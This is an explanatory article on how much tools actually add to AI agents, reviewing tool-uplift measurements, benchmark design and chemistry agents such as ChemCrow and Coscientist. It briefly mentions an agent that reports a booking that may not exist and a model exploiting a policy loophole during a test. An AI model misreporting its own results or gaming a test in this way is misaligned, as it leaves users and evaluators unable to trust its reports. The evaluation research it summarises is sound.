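# Overstated breakthroughs by tool-using AI systems, and cases where tools added little

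## What tool access adds to a model, and what a breakthrough claim asserts

A tool-using AI system is a language model connected to outside software or equipment, such as a search engine, a code interpreter, a chemistry database or a robot that weighs out powders. Since about 2023, companies and university groups have credited such systems with new materials, chemical syntheses, mathematical results and complete research papers. Some of those claims have held up. Others turned out to be smaller than announced when outsiders re-examined them, and in some controlled comparisons the tools added little or made the answers worse. A headline about a tool-using system usually combines several assertions, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another, so sorting the claims requires a few terms.

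### From text to tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces text. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the bare model responds to one prompt and then stops, with no loop and no memory between calls. Anything it tells a user about today's share prices or a company's files has to come from its training or the text in front of it, and it can multiply two large numbers only by writing digits.

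A tool is an external function that the model can call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the procedure, which is much the same everywhere:

1. A developer describes each available tool (its name, what it does, what inputs it takes) and puts the descriptions into the model's input along with the user's question.
2. The model writes a structured request in place of a final answer. For a calculator, the request might contain "48317 × 9206".
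3. An ordinary program reads the request and runs the function. The model itself never runs anything.
4. The program adds the result, 444,806,302, to the model's input and calls the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer with no further request in it, or the program hits a limit.

The model still contributes only text. It has to pick the right tool, fill in the right inputs and interpret the result, and it can go wrong at any of these steps even when the tool works perfectly. Anthropic says Claude calls certain standard tools more reliably than custom-built equivalents because it was trained on thousands of successful runs with those exact formats. The same tool can therefore help one model more than another.

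An agent is a language model that chooses actions, calls tools and uses the results over several steps. The scaffold is the prompts and program around the model that run its steps, memory and tool calls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also counts the tools themselves as part of the scaffolding, while Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions and "harness" for the loop that executes them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent's score as a measurement of the model and the scaffold working together. However the terms are defined, changing the scaffold can change the score even when the model stays the same.

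### Measuring what the tools add

Tool uplift is a subtraction:

tool uplift = score of the model with tools − score of the same model without tools, on the same tasks

A baseline is the simpler system or method against which someone measures a gain. Announcements often use a baseline other than the same model without tools, such as last year's model or a rival's product, so the gain they report does not isolate the effect of the tools.

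Suppose a company's old model solves 40 out of 100 problems without tools, and its new model solves 70 with a search engine and a code interpreter. In a press release, the company credits the tools with the gain of 30. Checking that claim requires the new model's score without tools, which the company has not published.

| New model without tools (unpublished) | New model with tools | Tool uplift | Gain from changing the model |
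|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 70 | +25 | +5 |
| 66 | 70 | +4 | +26 |
| 74 | 70 | −4 | +34 |

All three rows are consistent with the press release. In the first, the tools produced nearly all of the improvement. In the second, they produced almost none, and in the third, the model would have scored higher without them. The third row is realistic. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with and without tools on problems padded with distracting text, and the tools lowered accuracy. A fourth measurement, the old model with tools, would show whether the gain from tools depends on the model.

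Suppose a company reports only that its model scored 70% on a hard examination with tools. That score measures what the model and tools can do together, which is what most users care about, but readers can't tell from it how much the tools contributed.

### Why a single tool might change so much

Many people expect tools to multiply a model's ability rather than add a little to it, and they have a decent argument. Most useful tasks are chains of steps, and one missing operation can block the whole chain, so a tool that supplies it can make the entire task possible. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons a model might need a tool: the computation is too large, the model lacks the knowledge, or the operation needs reliable execution.

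Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a task has five steps and fails if any step fails. A model completes each of the first four steps 95% of the time, but the fifth, a long calculation, only 2% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task 0.95⁴ × 0.02 of the time, or about 1.6%. A tool that raises the success rate on the fifth step to 95% would raise the completion rate to about 77% without making the model better at anything else.

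*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves that the set of solutions a model can produce with some minimum probability is strictly larger with a tool than without it. The proof uses a problem whose answer includes the output of an idealised hash function, which turns any input into a string of *m* random-looking bits. A model that can call the function is certain to get the string, while a model restricted to text has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which for a 256-bit string is effectively never. The paper also argues that tools let a model fit more computation into limited space. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), but a model working in prose would have to write out every check and would run out of room.

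The proof is sound, but it only shows what is possible. One half of it relies on the fact that a model can always ignore a tool, and so loses nothing by having one. In practice, models do not reliably ignore tools when they should. Sun and colleagues found that agents tend to call tools indiscriminately, even for questions the model could answer directly. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) adds that giving tools to an already strong reasoning model is not straightforward, because developers have to change behavior that training has largely established.

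By the same arithmetic, a tool makes a visible difference only if it supplies the one thing missing. If two of the five steps succeed 2% of the time, fixing one of them raises the completion rate from 0.03% to 1.6%, and an observer would reasonably conclude that the tool did nothing.

Lin and Xu's own experiments do show large gains. They gave 512 hard competition problems to a small model, Qwen3-8B, and to a version of it with a Python interpreter, and counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the tool-using version and 1.8% only by the text-only one, a net gain of 13.6 points. Even on the more abstract problems, where calculation helps least, the tool-using version led by about nine points. But Lin and Xu had also trained that version to use the interpreter, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the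 tool itself.

### The five premises of a headline claim

A headline such as "AI agent discovers new material" or "tools double AI's score" rests on up to five premises:

1. The tools caused the gain.
2. The result is new.
3. The system did the work, and did it to the stated standard.
4. The score is valid.
5. The performance repeats.

The first question, tool uplift, arises with ChemCrow and Coscientist, two chemistry agents from 2023 that gave GPT-4 access to specialist tools.

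A system can produce a correct and useful result that is not new, either by finding it in the literature or by independently reaching a result already published there. The dispute over A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, was partly about whether its results were new.

The third premise concerns the difference between what an agent reports and what it did. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking. Its success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In research, the equivalent questions are whether the sample contains the compound, whether the proof is valid, and how much undisclosed work a human did.

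A benchmark score can be too high if the answers reached the system through its training data or tools, or too low if the grader is faulty. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, required a script without specifying where to save it, and agents that saved it in the wrong place failed. Anthropic's engineers also describe a model that "failed" a flight-booking test because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better deal.

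The way a developer counts repeated attempts can greatly change the headline result. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts and tries three times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 98%, but the chance that all three succeed is 42%. A developer who publishes only the first number, without mentioning the failed attempts, tells readers little about how reliably the agent will work in ordinary use. The same concern applies to showcase outputs, such as the papers from The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built to automate research from idea to manuscript.

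A claim can fail on one premise and stand on the rest. A robot that makes a well-known compound perfectly in ten out of ten attempts fails only on novelty. An agent that finds a correct new theorem once in a thousand attempts fails only on repeatability. That failure hardly matters if the claim is about the theorem, because a proof needs to be found only once, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that mathematicians can now rely on the agent. The importance of each premise therefore depends on the claim. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic announced that its newest models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning they had written it in a form that a computer can check line by line. The theorem's novelty didn't matter for that claim, and the checking program could settle correctness. The same announcement credits the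 models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, a claim that rests mostly on novelty.

### Helping a model and helping a person

Tool uplift compares a model with tools to the same model without them. People often confuse it with uplift to a person, which compares someone who has AI with someone who does not. In the second comparison, the AI is the tool. Neither number predicts the other very well.

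Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured the second kind in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work, without human guidance, through tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk virus), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant (P = 0.759), but that does not prove that AI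 had no effect. With nine successes in total, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, as the trial team acknowledged in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to a quarter and also with AI multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

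Their other measurements suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate, which the team made after seeing the results, puts the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a range that includes no improvement.

A trial like this tests the participants as well as the models. One of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this point and noted that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though photographs of a failing experiment might have helped with troubleshooting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that on biology tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Yet the models alone often beat the novices using them, so a person can gain a lot from a model without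 making full use of its abilities.

The models' mistakes contributed to the laboratory result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task, only 29 used a combination of fragments and method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, which is a reason to expect a larger effect if someone repeats the trial. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their figures to estimate what novices could do with additional scaffolds and tools added to the models.

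## How much of an agent's score the tools themselves supply

Tool uplift is the net change in an agent's score when it has tools. If a calculator corrects ten of a model's answers but the work of calling it makes the model get twelve others wrong, the net figure is a loss of two, which doesn't show the size of either effect. To learn whether tools caused a gain, researchers have to measure the two effects separately. Several groups did so in 2026, and their results range from a loss of 33 points to a gain of more than 41.

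### The tool-use tax

Zhang and colleagues, whose padded arithmetic problems came up earlier, assembled a tool-using agent one part at a time. They gave each model the same questions under four conditions:

1. The model reasons in ordinary prose, without tools.
2. The model still has no tools, but has to write in the strict format of tool calling.
3. The model can call tools and goes through the full back-and-forth, but every tool is a dummy that returns nothing useful.
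4. The tools work.

Each condition adds one ingredient to the one before it, so subtracting neighbouring scores gives the effect of each ingredient:

accuracy with tools − accuracy without tools = formatting cost + calling-procedure cost + gain from real execution

Both effects usually lower the score. Together they make up the tool-use tax, the performance a model loses to the format and procedure of calling tools before any tool returns something useful.

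GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 14.12 points lower with a calculator than without one on altered versions of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. It scored 90.72% in prose, 86.76% in the tool-calling format, 48.84% with a dummy calculator and 76.60% with a real one. The format therefore lowered its score by 3.96 points and the calling procedure lowered it by another 37.92, while real execution raised it by 27.76.

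| Questions | Model | Formatting | Calling procedure | Real execution | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| Question answering | Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| Question answering | Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
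| Question answering | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

The lower three rows come from HotpotQA, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several passages. The model had tools for searching and reading them, and these still lowered the scores, but only by 0.62 to 2.47 points. Zhang and colleagues think arithmetic suffers more because each step depends on the last, so one mistake in the calling procedure spoils all the later steps, whereas a model that searches badly can often still answer from partial evidence or memory. On the arithmetic problems, the most common failure was stopping after too few successful calculations.

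The −37.92 depends partly on the choice of dummy calculator. A dummy calculator is worse than no calculator, because a model that requests 48 × 12 and gets an empty reply may give up on a calculation it could have done itself. The gain measured for the real calculator then includes questions the model missed only because of the dummy. The overlap figures fit this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini answered 780 questions correctly with the real calculator and wrongly with the dummy, and it had also solved 744 of those 780 (95.4%) in plain prose. By this measure, only 36 questions out of about 2,500 needed the calculator. A different dummy would change the split between loss and gain, but not the net loss of 14.12 points.

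The loss seems to occur even without distracting text around a problem, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an effect of such text. In their "Base" column, apparently the questions without added text, GPT-4.1-mini dropped from 93.2% to 75.4%, a bigger loss than its average. In another test, they rigged the calculator to return the correct final answer whatever the model entered. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.24%, about eight points below its score in prose, so better calculation could not fix the whole problem.

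Two things limit what the arithmetic result shows. A model that scores 90.72% unaided can gain at most 9.28 points from a perfect tool, so the test had far more room to show harm than benefit. Some of the loss from adding tools also comes from poor engineering. Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on that decides whether to make the agent take another step each time it tries to finish. Together with a prompt to reflect after each calculation, this raised Qwen3-4B's score on held-out questions from 50.64% to 74.88%. That recovered about three quarters of the loss, but the model still scored higher without tools (82.64%).

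### Which problems the tools open up

An average score also does not show which problems an agent solves. If an agent solves 70 out of 100 problems with tools and 70 without, the two sets of solved problems might be identical, or they might share only 40. In the second case, the agent solves 30 problems only with tools and 30 others only without them. Solved-set analysis compares the two sets to find such differences.

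Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, applied it to Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open agents that answer questions about pictures by writing code to crop, enlarge or measure them. In one example, an agent was asked what a glove in a photograph of street food is made of. It wrote and ran a program before answering, but the program only reloaded the original picture and displayed it unchanged.

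The study compared each agent with two systems that used no tools. One was the same agent, instructed not to write code. The other, the Pure-Text Reasoner, was a separate model that sees the pictures but reasons only in words. It was trained on data from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's, with every tool call removed. At least one of these two systems solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved.

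On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, its answers compare with those of its tool-free self as follows:

| | Right without tools | Wrong without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right with tools | 52.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong with tools | 9.4% | 29.0% |

The tools corrected 9.3% of the answers and made 9.4% wrong, so their net effect was about zero. Thyme did barely better, with 4.5% corrected and 4.0% made wrong.

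The overlap percentages probably make the tools look a little more redundant than they are, because a problem counts as solvable without tools if either of two systems gets it right. Thyme's 96.0% is also less surprising because Thyme seldom uses its tools, so it would naturally solve much the same problems without them. Guo and colleagues had 804 of its tool-calling runs to classify, compared with more than 28,000 for DeepEyesV2. But chance may make the tools look more useful than they are. Some of the 6.8% may be luck, since two runs of the same model rarely agree on every question.

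A more serious objection, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge, is that forbidding code puts the agent in a situation it never met in training. This should lower the tool-free score and exaggerate the value of the tools. In most cases the score didn't fall despite this handicap, which strengthens those results. The objection matters more where the score did fall. On TreeBench, a test of finding details in cluttered scenes, DeepEyesV2 dropped from 41.5% to 33.1% without tools, but the Pure-Text Reasoner scored 42.2%, so the drop may be due more to the unfamiliar situation than to the missing tools. However, a much larger model rewrote the explanations on which the Pure-Text Reasoner trained, so it may have done better because of its training data.

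On ChartQA, a test of reading charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with tools, while it and the Pure-Text Reasoner both scored about 83% without them. Guo and colleagues then edited the agent's transcripts in two ways before letting it give a final answer. The format-only version kept the agent's code and blanked out the result, while the result-only version deleted the code and kept the result. On ChartQA the agent scored 87.1% with the code alone and 80.2% with the result alone. Most of the advantage therefore survived without any output from the tool, and seems to have come from writing the program. The result did matter on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, where blanking it cut the score from 52.2% to 48.0%, roughly the tool-free level. Thyme depended slightly more on results than on format, but its scores moved little under either edit.

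### A simulator that the models cannot imitate

Without tools, current models can do grade-school sums and describe gloves, but they cannot work out what happens when brine meets rock in a geothermal well. Engineers and environmental consultants answer such questions with PHREEQC, a program that computes which minerals dissolve in water, which precipitate and how fast. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions, from 21 scenarios, whose answers are quantities the program calculates. An agent had 24 steps to write the input file, run the simulator, find the number in an output that could exceed 800,000 characters, and record the letter of its answer.

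| Model | Best score without tools | With the simulator | Tool uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | +41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 84.0% | +41.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 72.5% | +37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 54.0% | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | +15.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 40.5% | 23.5% | −17.0 |

Longer reasoning did not make up for the lack of tools. When told to think step by step, Sonnet wrote 140 times as much text, but its tool-free score rose by only six points, to the 43.0% in the table.

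With the simulator, Opus got 97 questions right that it had missed without it and missed 14 it had previously got right, a net gain of 41.5 points on 200 questions. GPT-5.1 gained 62 and lost 32. Zhang, Qomi and colleagues take the losses as evidence that tools cause models to lose some correct answers while gaining others, but many of Opus's 14 lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Guessing among four options scores about 25%, and the unaided models were plainly guessing often. Sonnet, asked for a direct answer, chose C for 101 of the 200 questions, though C was right for only 48. With the simulator, Opus got 83.3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly and 83.6% of those it had previously missed. If its earlier correct answers had reflected real knowledge, we would expect it to do better on the first group.

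Gemini lost 17 points because it ran out of steps and gave no answer to 150 of the 200 questions. It got 47 of the other 50 right. The interface caused the problem by saving the simulator's output to a file and giving the model a table of contents, so the model had to look up the relevant lines itself. When the researchers pasted the output directly into the model's input, cut to 100,000 characters, Gemini scored 47.0%, which was 6.5 points above its best tool-free result. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also did better this way, by 9.5 and 7.5 points, while the three strongest models did slightly worse.

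Zhang, Qomi and colleagues built their test from questions that require the simulator, while GSM8K questions hardly require a calculator. Each choice of questions largely determines how much the tools appear to help, as also happened in chemistry with an agent called ChemToolAgent. Neither the simulator experiment nor the GSM8K one can show how much tools add to an average task, if there is such a thing.

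### Who wrote the tools, and for whom

A web agent can do most things on a website by clicking and typing. Developers also give such agents higher-level tools, such as a search function that replaces a string of clicks with one call. Some of these tools are interfaces that programmers wrote, and others are short programs that a language model wrote after practising on the site.

In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested human-written and model-written tools with five models on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on copies of a shop, a forum, a map and other sites. Human-written tools raised every model's score, by 12.4 to 19.6 points. On a second benchmark with more visual tasks, they added 3.4 to 8.2 points. Tools written by GPT-5-mini helped the weaker models (GPT-5-nano by 4.2 points, Mistral Large by 4.9), made little difference to GPT-5-mini itself and lowered the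 stronger GPT-5's score by two points. A library written by the older GPT-4o gave steady gains across both benchmarks only to GPT-5-nano, the one model clearly weaker than GPT-4o.

They then kept the model using the tools fixed and varied which model wrote them. On the forum tasks, GPT-5 solved 47.4% with ordinary browsing, 37.7% with tools written by GPT-4o and 48.2% with tools it had written itself. GPT-5-nano solved 17.5% with ordinary browsing and improved with every set of tools, reaching 29.8% with GPT-5's. Lou and colleagues conclude that a model-written tool passes on the competence of the model that wrote it, which helps a weaker model but is of little use to a stronger one. They checked this on only one website for each of the two tool-writing methods, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the direction was consistent. Earlier researchers had each tested one source of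 tools on a few models and reached opposite conclusions about whether weak or strong models benefit more.

Even the human-written tools look less impressive against a different baseline. They raised GPT-5's score from 36.5% to 49.9% within one agent framework, but GPT-5 scored 52.9% with no extra tools in another framework, which also gave it screenshots. The comparison is loose because the frameworks differ in several ways, but tools can evidently add 13 points within a framework that limits the model's performance.

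In 2024 the developers of SWE-agent, a programming agent, reported that it solved 10.7 percentage points more tasks with purpose-built tools for viewing and editing files than with a plain command line. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three tool sets in two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex: the full default set, a command line without the editing tools, and a single tool for running code. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points. The cost of using the single tool ranged from 24.6% less than the cheaper of the other two sets, for Claude on computing tasks, to 14.4% more, for Claude on repairing existing software, though the increase was not statistically significant. The experiment suggests that once an agent can run code, adding specialised tools mostly affects cost. It doesn't show that agents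 can do without tools, since all three sets let them run programs.

### Elaborate search and simple search

The same question arises with systems that search for new mathematical results by writing programs. In this method, called code evolution, a language model proposes programs, a scoring program runs and grades them, and the system returns promising ones to the model to improve. Additional mechanisms keep the pool of programs varied. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is a similar system with public code.

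In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested how much that machinery contributes. Two of the three had ties to Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve. Their simplest baseline asks the model for many programs independently, runs them all and keeps the best. A second baseline works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of how well they scored. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method, the simplest baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the second did so on six.

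These results are only suggestive. The experiments were expensive, so ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and a lucky or unlucky run could shift the tally. AlphaEvolve's published results also beat the better baseline on five of the nine problems. The margin was wide on one of them, finding how many spheres can touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions, where AlphaEvolve reached 593 and both baselines stopped at 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, but nobody outside the company can say how much of its lead came from these advantages.

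The pattern recurred elsewhere. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation tasks, and the baseline that works in rounds beat AIDE, a specialised system, on six of ten machine-learning competitions. The researchers also used several systems to design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. On new questions, every scaffold did worse than asking the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer. The search had mostly picked scaffolds that scored well by luck on a small set of practice questions.

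Work that people did before the search began mattered more. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains a page of expert hints. It found the best known packing in all three runs with the hints, and in one of three without them. On another problem, an inequality where lower numbers are better, AlphaEvolve and all the other methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method, including the simplest, reached 0.3482.

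Picking the best of several hundred programs requires a tool that can run and score each one, and the simple baselines rely on that tool as much as AlphaEvolve does. An announcement that credits a discovery to a sophisticated evolutionary agent may still credit the wrong component, because a plain loop with the same scorer and the same expert framing might have found it.

### Scores for current models

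Most of these experiments used small or superseded models, and the same subtraction would be useful for the strongest ones. Developers sometimes publish scores both with and without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. On the 2,500-question test Humanity's Last Exam, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other tools, according to an online summary of its results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

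The model scored 7.9 points higher with tools, a gain of about 200 questions, but it could reach nearly nine tenths of its with-tools score by reasoning alone. Some of the gain may not come from the tools, because the agent in the with-tools condition could also work through as many as three million tokens, condensing its notes along the way. An agent with search may also find the exam's answers online, so Anthropic blocked pages known to discuss the test and marked down answers that came from them.

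A matched pair of scores can still mislead if the scaffold changes along with the tools. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two results for the same OpenAI model on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 62.7% with a neutral one that treats every company's models alike. The 37-point difference is several times Mythos Preview's tool uplift.

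### When a tool should help

A short formula reconciles most of these results. Let *p* be the share of problems a model solves without tools, *r* the share of its failures that the tools repair, and *d* the share of its successes that they spoil. Then

tool uplift = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *d*

For Opus and the water-chemistry simulator, *p* was 0.42, *r* about 0.84 and *d* about 0.17, which gives the 41.5-point gain. With the same repair and spoilage rates on a test it already solved 90% of the time, Opus would lose nearly 7 points, because the tool would have few failures to repair and many successes to spoil. Similarly, GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.72% of grade-school arithmetic problems unaided, so it needed a repair rate almost ten times its spoilage rate to break even.

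A tool should help when it supplies an operation the model lacks and the gain from that operation exceeds the performance lost by using the tool. Even an accurate tool that the model calls correctly may not meet both conditions.

This also bears on the objection that the negative results come from weak models and will disappear as models improve. Stronger models do seem to lose less to the difficulty of operating a tool. The three best agents in the simulator test coped with an interface that Gemini could not handle, and they gained the most. But stronger models also solve more problems unaided, which leaves less for a tool to add, and GPT-5 gained nothing from shortcuts that helped GPT-5-nano. Which effect is larger depends on the tool. A simulator, a laboratory instrument or a database of facts newer than the training data supplies something that general ability cannot replace, so better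 models should get more out of it. A calculator for small sums, or a script that packages another model's know-how, becomes less useful as the model learns to do the same work unaided.

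## Chemistry agents: how the choice of tasks and comparisons changed the result

ChemCrow and Coscientist did much to spread the idea that tools can enable a general model to do practical chemistry. Both used GPT-4, made real compounds with laboratory robots, and did better than GPT-4 alone on most of the tasks their developers chose. Another group then built an improved version of ChemCrow and tested it on a much wider range of questions. The tools improved performance enormously on some questions and reduced it on others.

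### What the two agents did

ChemCrow had 18 tools. Some were general, such as web search and a Python interpreter. Others looked up a molecule's price, checked the molecule against lists of chemical weapons, predicted the product of a reaction or planned a synthesis. Bran, Cox and colleagues described the agent in a 2023 preprint, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, and published a revised version in a journal in 2024.

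When a user asked for an insect repellent, ChemCrow chose DEET, planned a synthesis and sent the instructions to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory. If the robot's software rejected a procedure, for using too little solvent, for instance, ChemCrow corrected the procedure and tried again. It made three known catalysts the same way. Each product had the expected molecular mass, which is good evidence that the reaction worked but doesn't show the yield. ChemCrow also trained a small machine-learning model to find a molecule that absorbs light at 369 nanometres. Chemists made the molecule it suggested, which was new and absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres.

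Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, described Coscientist, an agent with four commands for searching the web, running Python, consulting equipment manuals and carrying out experiments. The most ambitious of the six kinds of task they demonstrated was to run two standard reactions for joining carbon atoms, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. Coscientist looked up the conditions, picked compatible reagents from those on hand, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The program used the wrong name for a heater command, so the agent consulted the manual and fixed it. Both target products formed. People carried the plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

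Boiko and colleagues tested Coscientist's synthesis planning on seven compounds, grading each written procedure from 1 to 5 on a scale they acknowledged was subjective. GPT-4 with web search got the maximum score in every trial for four compounds, including aspirin, and was the only system to produce an acceptable route to ibuprofen. On ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, it scored below some models without search, possibly because these compounds are so common that instructions for making them were already in the models' training data.

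Boiko and colleagues also had GPT-4 make 20 guesses at the best reaction conditions in published tables of yields. It beat Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method, but that may have been a weak baseline. Even after many rounds, the conditions Bayesian optimisation tried were on average no better than random picks.

### Why the chemists and the language model disagreed

Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks to measure how much the tools helped. Four chemists scored the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. To hide which system wrote which answer, the team shuffled the order and had a model rewrite ChemCrow's output in an ordinary style. ChemCrow scored 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy and GPT-4 scored 4.79, according to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, which one of ChemCrow's developers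 co-wrote.

A separate copy of GPT-4, instructed to grade like a teacher, gave higher marks to the answers written without tools. One task was to plan a synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst. ChemCrow proposed a single step, with quantities and conditions. GPT-4 without tools proposed six steps, several of which added and removed protecting groups for no reason, and the route did not lead to the catalyst. The grader gave this second answer the higher mark, and its comments credited GPT-4 with a "deep understanding of organic synthesis".

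The model grader could assess whether an answer addressed the question and looked complete, but it lacked the chemistry knowledge to detect when a reaction would not give the stated product. The chemists could detect these errors, partly because the team had converted the chemical names into drawings. Neither evaluation could show whether a plausible plan would work in the lab. The chemists' scores also depended on how the team prepared the answers. GPT-4's chemical names often did not match the reactions it described, so someone had to interpret its answers before drawing them, which could have raised or lowered its score.

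The chemists' verdict is still much more credible than the other, but it applies only to tasks that Bran and colleagues designed to test the use of chemistry tools. They also told ChemCrow to favour its tools over its own knowledge. Even so, GPT-4 did better on the easy tasks that it could answer from memory, including the synthesis of DEET. That synthesis was one of ChemCrow's main laboratory demonstrations, so in this case ChemCrow needed its tools to operate the robot, but they did not improve the written plan.

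Bran and colleagues weakened some of their claims between the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, they reported that the chemists rated ChemCrow higher on all three measures. In the journal version, they describe the two systems as similar in quality of reasoning, as one would expect when GPT-4 does the reasoning in both, although their conclusion still lists reasoning among ChemCrow's advantages. They also added that a person with the same tools could probably have got the same syntheses by using them one at a time.

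An appendix to the preprint points to the weakness that later tests found. The team ran one task five times, asking ChemCrow to compare what two catalysts do to the same starting material. The tools gave the right products every time, but in two of the five runs GPT-4 misread the text code for one product as containing a double bond and wrongly explained the difference between the reactions.

### The same idea on a thousand questions

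Yu, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Tooling or Not Tooling?*, rebuilt ChemCrow as ChemToolAgent, an agent with 29 tools, and tested it on more than a thousand questions. They repaired ChemCrow's broken tools, replaced a web search that cut off long results, and added a lookup for PubChem, a large public database of compounds. They also added programs that predict a molecule's properties or convert between ways of writing it down. The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

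The specialised questions came from SMolInstruct, a collection of 14 kinds of operation on molecules and reactions, with 50 questions of each kind. The exam-style questions included 70 multiple-choice questions at high-school and college level and 223 college problems, many of them calculations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of these. Its last column gives the scores of a specialist program without a general language model controlling it.

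| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools | Specialist program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical name to formula | 12.0 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 12.0 | 78.0 | 22.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| Suggest starting materials | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Predict clinical toxicity | 36.0 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 90.0 |
| College problems | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | – |
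| Multiple-choice exam | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 | – |

On reaction tasks, the models failed almost completely without tools and got respectable scores with them, but the specialist program gets almost exactly the same scores by itself. The language model interpreted the request, chose the program and passed on its answer. That is useful to a chemist who doesn't know the software, but it is not evidence of better chemical reasoning.

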